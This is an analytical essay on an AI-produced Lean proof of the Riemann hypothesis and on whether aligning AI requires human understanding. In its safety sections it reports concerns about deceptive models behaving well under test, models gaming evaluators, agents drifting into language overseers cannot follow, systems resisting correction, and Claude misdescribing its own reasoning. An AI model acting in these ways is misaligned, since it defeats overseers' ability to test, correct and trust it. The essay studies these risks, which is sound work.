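Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map that divides the proof into 14 components, describes the other two steps as well understood. The second step uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one automorphic form into another. When the sum covers numbers up to a million, the chain has about 1,000 lifts, the square root of a million. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

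The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

- Experts had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis long before anyone proved it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written ones accepted the proof.

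Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent kernels finished checking the proof in under 28 minutes.

Only the first check requires human understanding, and it is easy to get wrong. The zeta function has no value at the number 1, but Lean assigns it an arbitrary value there. Fukui reports that if this value had been zero, an early version of the statement would have made the hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the statement now excludes the number 1.

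### From 60,000 pages to 700

Alpöge published no written proof. His announcement said that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated that figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge explained that he could not produce anything readable, so he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible.

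The code was not much easier to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the code's 175,000 files contained comments. But the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports. The interview appeared on 24 November. The next day Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version about 150 times shorter. Other mathematicians were already writing guides:

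| Account | Date | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Any explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Sernau's compact version, in Lean | 25 November | 76,000 lines | An account in ordinary mathematical language |
| Liu's written proof | End of November | About 700 pages | A computer check of the text |
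| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short | Proof of a key arithmetic estimate |

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide meant to help readers study the proof, and it lists what remains to be written. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives the short derivation. So by early December, no account was both short and complete.

The closest to a complete written proof is Liu's (2026) *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which covers a wider family of functions that includes the zeta function. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. The computer checks do not apply to Liu's text, so experts will have to read it to find out whether it is right.

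A written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem can be different arguments, so someone could fully understand the written proof and still not know why the Lean proof works. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a case from October. OpenAI had announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and three researchers showed that its Lean proof did not correspond to its written one.

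Liu also reports that on 29 November two papers, one by Liu and one by the AI company AxiomMath, applied the method to more zeta functions. Applying an idea to a new problem is usually a good sign of understanding it. But AI systems helped Liu write the 700-page account, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human.

People are still trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration, partly to produce a readable proof. On 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

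### The human-written proof

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Alessandro Masullo had produced it without AI, that Brian Conrad of Stanford University had been studying it for months, and that it was "so far looking good". The draft is 940 pages long, and Vakil had hoped to spend another year polishing it.

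About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said experts could not yet judge whether the method succeeds. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, is sceptical of Masullo's proof but says he could be wrong. He does not trust the AI objections either, because ChatGPT often raises objections that sound serious but are easy to fix.

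So an expert can spend months on a proof that its author understands and still not know whether it is right. If reading 940 pages that carefully takes six months, 60,000 pages would take about 32 years, and Liu's 700 would take four to five months.

### An AI-made proof that experts understood

Experts had much less trouble with another AI-made proof from the same month. It proves a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 about when quantum computers can be far faster than ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof in early November 2026, on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote in his post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through it and understood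 it.

The theorem concerns formulas that turn a list of bits into a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is how much the result typically changes when that bit flips. If a formula has a low degree, meaning that it never multiplies more than a few bits together, and its result varies noticeably from one list to another, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence.

A majority vote among a million people shows why the degree matters. If everyone votes at random, the winner varies, but any one person's vote decides the result less than once in 1,000 elections. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no low-degree formula can reproduce a majority vote.

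The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data a few times is a low-degree formula of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on. For most inputs, the unread bits soon hardly matter. So a quantum computer usually cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

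Anthropic models produced both proofs, and Lean certified both, so being found by a machine cannot by itself explain why the Riemann proof is hard to understand. The breadth of its argument is a more likely reason. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

The size of a Lean file is also a poor guide to difficulty. Fukui reports that in September 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was more than 13 million lines long, though specialists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

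### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible. On that view, Alpöge's code may show that the Riemann hypothesis is true without yet being a proof in the full sense. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Calegari disagrees. Until recently a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but he thinks having a proof and understanding it are now "two quite different things". He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks releasing it lets everybody start working to understand it.

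Mathematicians already accept at least one theorem whose proof nobody has read in full. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced it complete in 1983, but one part remained unproved until 2004. Still, each article was written by an expert who could explain it, so the proof could meet De Toffoli and Duede's requirement if that requirement applies to a community instead of one person. The Riemann code did not meet even that weaker standard on the day Alpöge released it.

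In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should be rewarded less for being first to prove something and more for digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. On the day Alpöge's result was announced, Tao ranked it the least digested of three new AI-assisted results.

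The amount of work needed to understand AI-made proofs is growing quickly. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt", and argues that people must close this gap because methods can spread only through people's minds. That is doubtful. Claude helped Sernau simplify the Riemann proof, and AI systems may soon apply the proof's methods to new problems whether or not people have understood them. But people who want to understand the results will still have to do that work themselves.

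### Designs that physicists could not explain

Mario Krenn expects computers to produce physics that physicists cannot understand, and he has already published computer-made physics that baffled them for a while. In 2025 he and two colleagues released 50 designs for detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. A program found the designs by searching through possible arrangements of lasers and mirrors, and in simulations many of them outperformed human experts' plans.

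In 2025, Quanta Magazine described one surprising design from this work. The program had added a three-kilometre-long ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. Physicists took months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise through a principle Russian theorists had described decades earlier. They had not yet explained many of the other designs.

These designs are harder to judge than proofs, because a simulation is only as accurate as its model of the equipment. But the ring, like the network that multiplies on a clock face, made sense once somebody applied an idea that had already been published. Krenn's prediction would be more worrying if physicists still didn't understand the designs after years of trying and after other AI systems had tried to explain them.

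### Length, exposition, time or a cognitive limit

Rewriting should help if a proof is hard to understand only because it is too long or badly written, and it did help with the Riemann proof. In under two weeks, rewriting cut the proof from 60,000 pages to about 700, with no change in human intelligence. Part of the reduction comes from citing published theorems instead of proving them again, but a human reader would do that too.

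People may also be confused because they have had too little time. Torres reports that Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not publish full accounts of it until about 2006. That people are still confused after only two weeks therefore shows little.

A true cognitive limit could take two forms. The first is that the proof might need a concept people cannot form, the kind of closure McGinn had in mind. The Riemann proof shows no sign of this. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador is a neuroscientist and warns that his map of the proof is automatic,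 but theta lifts and automorphic forms were in the literature long before Claude used them.

Alternatively, people might be able to understand every step of a proof that is too long for them to understand as a whole. Gödel showed that some short statements have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system. Adding a stronger axiom can make such a proof short, but people first have to find the axiom and have reason to believe it. Otherwise, even people with edited genes might not live long enough to read the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is evidently not such a theorem.

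Researchers could look for a cognitive limit here as with trained networks, by giving experts a complete account and plenty of time. They could then change one of the proof's assumptions and ask the experts which steps would fail. Nobody has run such a test on an AI-made proof.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Mathematicians choose problems that people can state and care about, and experts study the famous results first. The hundreds of less famous results may include arguments that people would find much harder to understand, but few people have tried to read them.

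### What a proof reveals about the machine

The difficulty of a machine-made proof is only indirect evidence about how the machine works. A child can understand the answers of the network that adds on a clock face, but researchers had to examine the network's internals to find out how it produces them. Similarly, experts can follow every step of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof without knowing what happened inside the model that found it.

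A programmer could write a page of code that tries every string of symbols in turn and prints the first one that Lean accepts as a proof of some theorem. The program would be too slow to be practical, but she would understand it completely and still might not understand the proof it printed.

An AI system's account of how it found a proof would not close the gap either, because such accounts can be wrong. Claude, for example, gave a wrong account of how it did a simple addition. But an AI system might one day write a theory of why a training recipe works. People could test the theory's predictions before they understood it, just as they checked the Riemann proof before they could read it. They could then try to understand the theory without first understanding the system that wrote it, and whether they succeeded would depend on the theory's length and the ideas it used.

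## Expert judgement: does safety require understanding, and whose?

People have built capable AI systems largely by trial and error, which works as long as the errors are recoverable. Making such systems safe may take more understanding, because some errors could be too serious to learn from. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Experts disagree about whether anyone must understand a system to align it, and about whether people now alive are able to. Nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, so they are relying on judgement. Some of these experts also have a stake in the matter. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on raising human intelligence.

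### Amodei's brain scan

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for that growth but cannot predict exactly what will result. Amodei worries most about deception. A deceptive system might behave well whenever people test it, so he compares relying on behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

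He wants a test like a medical scan that would very likely find a model's faults. Developers would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again. This requires much less than a full explanation of the model, since a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how a brain thinks.

Anthropic has tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a fault to find, and it was a kind that people had already thought of.

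Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be at least three years before the scan. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but that would not close the gap. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. With 2027 a month away, researchers can describe many single neurons but cannot explain how a large model works as a whole.

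Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, warned in 2026 that people have a "narrowing window" to understand AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out their reasons. AI systems increasingly design other AI systems, so performance can improve while people learn less about how this happens. Systems that work together may also gradually stop using language that people can follow, and models may learn to give the answers their evaluators expect. Horvitz and West add that people might "lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

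They ask that people understand AI systems well enough to keep control and catch risks early, not that anyone understand every weight. They propose that systems that help develop AI should also produce explanations for people to examine, and that developers should encourage AI agents to communicate in ways people understand. Like OpenAI's sparse networks, these measures would make machines easier to understand without increasing human intelligence, though they might reduce performance.

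### The argument for waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that people now alive can understand enough. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement includes *Why would making humans smarter help?*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so people have to align the first one correctly.
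2. People now alive are unlikely to find a method that works, and could not reliably tell it from a plausible one that doesn't.
3. Somewhat abler people might manage both.
4. Biotechnology could produce such people, but AI companies would build a superintelligence first.
5. Governments should therefore stop that work, and people should use the time to raise human ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the halt, and present enhancement as the most promising of several ways to use it. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers, even with a hundred years to work, would choose a "plausible-sounding non-solution".

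Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years on the problem at MIRI. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve it. The goal in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that able, so the chance that even one is alive today is less than 1 per cent. The plan needs far less than Hsu's 100 standard deviations, and Benson-Tilsen would not go beyond seven because bigger changes to human biology carry bigger risks.

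Yudkowsky and Soares also depart from Hsu's argument in thinking that companies can grow a superintelligence without understanding it, which is why they want to stop these companies. They hope that more capable people would instead learn to "build" one from a theory of how it works. So they reject premise 3 for machines in general but accept something like it for safe machines.

The reason is step 1. Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough attempts, as the pioneers of flight solved their problem, though some of them died. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that a problem that allows only one attempt calls for theory, because "you can't let reality do your thinking for you".

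Developers get many attempts at aligning weaker systems, so step 1 holds only if what they learn does not carry over to a system powerful enough to resist correction. Step 2 rests mostly on the lack of progress so far, which does not show that people cannot learn what they do not yet know.

### Could a halt last long enough?

The genetic methods would not produce much more capable researchers before the 2060s. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) likewise estimates that it would take 40 to 50 years before large numbers of enhanced people could solve problems like this one. Benson-Tilsen concedes in his *FAQ* on the subject that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if human-level AI that can improve itself arrives within 15 years.

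He replies that nobody should be sure it will. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds it. The chance that nobody has done so after 40 years is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, it is 1.5 per cent. Benson-Tilsen uses such figures to argue that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still raise the chance of survival by a few percentage points. On the same figures, enhanced people would usually arrive too late without a halt.

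MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth the size of the largest runs of 2026, and have inspectors monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

The team also wants to restrict research, because better methods would undermine the limit. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and anyone could then train it within the limit. Restricting research is harder to verify than counting chips, although the team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods in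 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and says some are not ready for use.

An economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests how quickly such an agreement could weaken. In the model, two countries pause together, one six months behind the other. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that secretly restarted would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Once that time falls below about seven months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

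| Assumption in Gan's model | How long both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 19 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree to it |

Enhancement would need about fifteen times the longest of these. But Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions, and his timeline depends on growth in computing power, so a treaty that also limited chip manufacturing would lengthen it.

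The Non-Proliferation Treaty has restricted nuclear weapons since 1970 and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The MIRI team thinks that with superintelligence, even one failure would be too many. MIRI argues that not every country would have to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back the rest. But according to the draft itself, the political will does not yet exist. A halt of several decades is possible in principle, but it would require a much stronger agreement than any government has offered.

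### Would abler people be wiser?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people a step or two beyond Einstein to notice when they are fooling themselves, but nobody has evidence about people that able. Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test, a general argument that Nick Bostrom and a colleague devised. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. His first claim is doubtful because, if AI research needs exceptional people, as Hsu believes, a less able population would build dangerous machines later or not at all.

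Benson-Tilsen also lists reasons against his own case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he does not accept all of them. One is that extra intelligence might speed up alignment less than it speeds up work on making AI more powerful, which divides easily among many people and gives quick results. Alignment offers fewer useful experiments and depends more on patience and humility. He compares a person who becomes more capable but no wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control.

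One reader objected in the comments that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. This is weak evidence against the hope that high intelligence reliably leads people to the problem, since these people may have judged the danger small or had other things to do.

Benson-Tilsen answers that wisdom is itself a difficult mental task, so more capable people should be better at it. He also hopes that if enhancement is common, some enhanced people will happen to be wise. If one in a hundred were, 10,000 enhanced people would include 100 who were wise and 9,900 others who were equally free to join an AI company.

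The *Biosingularity* essay argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than machines. Developers can copy an AI system, pause it, return it to an earlier state, change its weights and record its calculations, but they can't do any of this to a person. Some very intelligent people are also ruthless and good at hiding it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people come "pre-aligned" because they share the same basic emotions and brain structure. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise ability slowly and rely on well-designed institutions. They accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable. The two sides are partly discussing different people, since the essay imagines IQs of 300 or more and millions of births a year, while seven standard deviations above the mean is an IQ of 205. There is more reason to expect ordinary human motives in modestly enhanced people, but such motives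 have often led people to abuse power.

Everyone else would still have to judge the enhanced researchers. If people now alive cannot tell a sound alignment method from a plausible failure, they could not tell whether the enhanced researchers had found a sound one, and would have to trust them.

### When checking is easier than finding

People can often check an answer they could not have found. It takes a while to find by hand the two primes that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 does. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks proofs that no human has read. If safety could be checked this way, people would not need to understand a machine, or even the argument that it was safe.

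Medicine shows that good tests can make up for missing theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could observe whether patients got better. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested.

Tests also have a statistical limit. If a system passes three million random tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million times. If it answers a billion requests a day, it could still fail nearly a thousand times daily. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will face.

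A mathematical guarantee can cover every case. Suppose a small network sets a robot's speed in metres per second from two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. The speed cannot exceed 2, because a is at most 1 and b is at least 0. We can prove this without testing every reading or knowing why training produced those weights. Programs can extend this reasoning through many layers, although the limits they prove often become too loose to be useful.

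The guarantee covers only what someone has managed to write down. A speed limit does not ensure that the robot avoids a child. To prove that the robot will avoid one, engineers would need an exact description of children, floors and collisions. For a system that gives advice, nobody can yet define "never misleads anyone" precisely enough for a computer to check. Without an agreed test for an answer to pass, people can neither find a correct answer nor check one.

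Even with an exact definition, it is easier to show that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. One harmful answer is enough to show danger, but proving safety requires ruling out harmful answers to every possible input, and there may be no short argument that does so.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who kept convincing themselves that they could make gold. But goldsmiths could expose a false alchemist by testing his metal centuries before anyone knew what was inside an atom, so a good test can be useful without a theory. Nobody has a comparable test for how a superintelligence will behave once it is too powerful to correct.

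They go too far in saying that people have "no way of checking" an alignment proposal made by AI. People can run its code, repeat its experiments and verify its mathematics. But they cannot verify in this way that the results will still hold for a much more capable system. The case for that is an argument in ordinary language, and such arguments are slow to check even in mathematics, as with Masullo's manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis.

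### Leaving the understanding to AI systems

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do the hard thinking about alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, says that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one route, in which developers would first create AI agents as competent and trustworthy as the best people alive, then ask them to solve what remains. The philosopher Will MacAskill expects a period when "vast quantities of AI labour" can help align each new generation of models. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* disputes his conclusion and explains that his hope depends on progress without sudden leaps.

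The MIRI team objects that early AI systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. That objection is decisive only if alignment needs insights that even the best human researchers couldn't reach. If alignment can be divided into many tasks of ordinary difficulty, a large number of human-level systems could do them. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is hard to divide this way, because a researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before she can contribute usefully.

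Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, but they had an exact statement to prove and a program to check the result. Alignment researchers have neither for the problem as a whole.

People who rely on AI system A to explain how system B works also face a regress. They have to decide whether A is right, and if they ask system C, they then need a reason to believe C. An AI system's explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong, as Claude's account of its own addition was.

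A regress of this kind can end. With Lean, it ends at a kernel short enough for people to examine. With an explanation of a network, it can end when people check the explanation's predictions of what the network will do. But they can't check the predictions that matter most, such as what a system would do if nobody could stop it, because nobody can safely create that situation.

Systems trained on similar data may share blind spots, so asking several of them helps less than it seems to. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and they miss them independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5 per cent of faults are invisible to every system, adding checkers can't bring the share of missed faults below 5 per cent.

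Another approach is to proceed in small steps, in which people check a system slightly more capable than they are, and that system then helps check the next. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, all ten steps in a sequence succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If each is 95 per cent reliable, that falls to about 60 per cent. These figures are for steps that fail independently, with no failures caught later. The odds would be better if people caught some failures later, and worse if a faulty system passed its faults on to its successors.

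### Facts that could settle the disagreement

The most important unknown is whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Researchers could test this by choosing a safety method in advance, applying it unchanged to increasingly able models, and recording where it stops working. If methods fail gradually, people will have warnings and further attempts. Sudden failure would make the case for needing a theory beforehand much stronger.

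A second question is how well people recognise bad alignment arguments. Experimenters could give researchers a mix of sound arguments and ones with hidden flaws, then measure how often they were confident but wrong, and whether more able researchers did better. A strong trend in that direction would support Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, although it might not continue beyond the ability of anyone now alive. If good tools or a second reader removed most of the errors, raising human ability would be less urgent.

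Amodei's plan depends on whether important faults leave traces people know how to look for. A harder version of Anthropic's exercise would include some models with no planted fault and others whose faults arose on their own in training. The teams would then have to say whether anything was wrong as well as what it was, and false alarms would count against them.

None of these experiments would show how much time is left. Amodei's approach needs years and Benson-Tilsen's needs decades, and the time available depends partly on what governments and companies decide.
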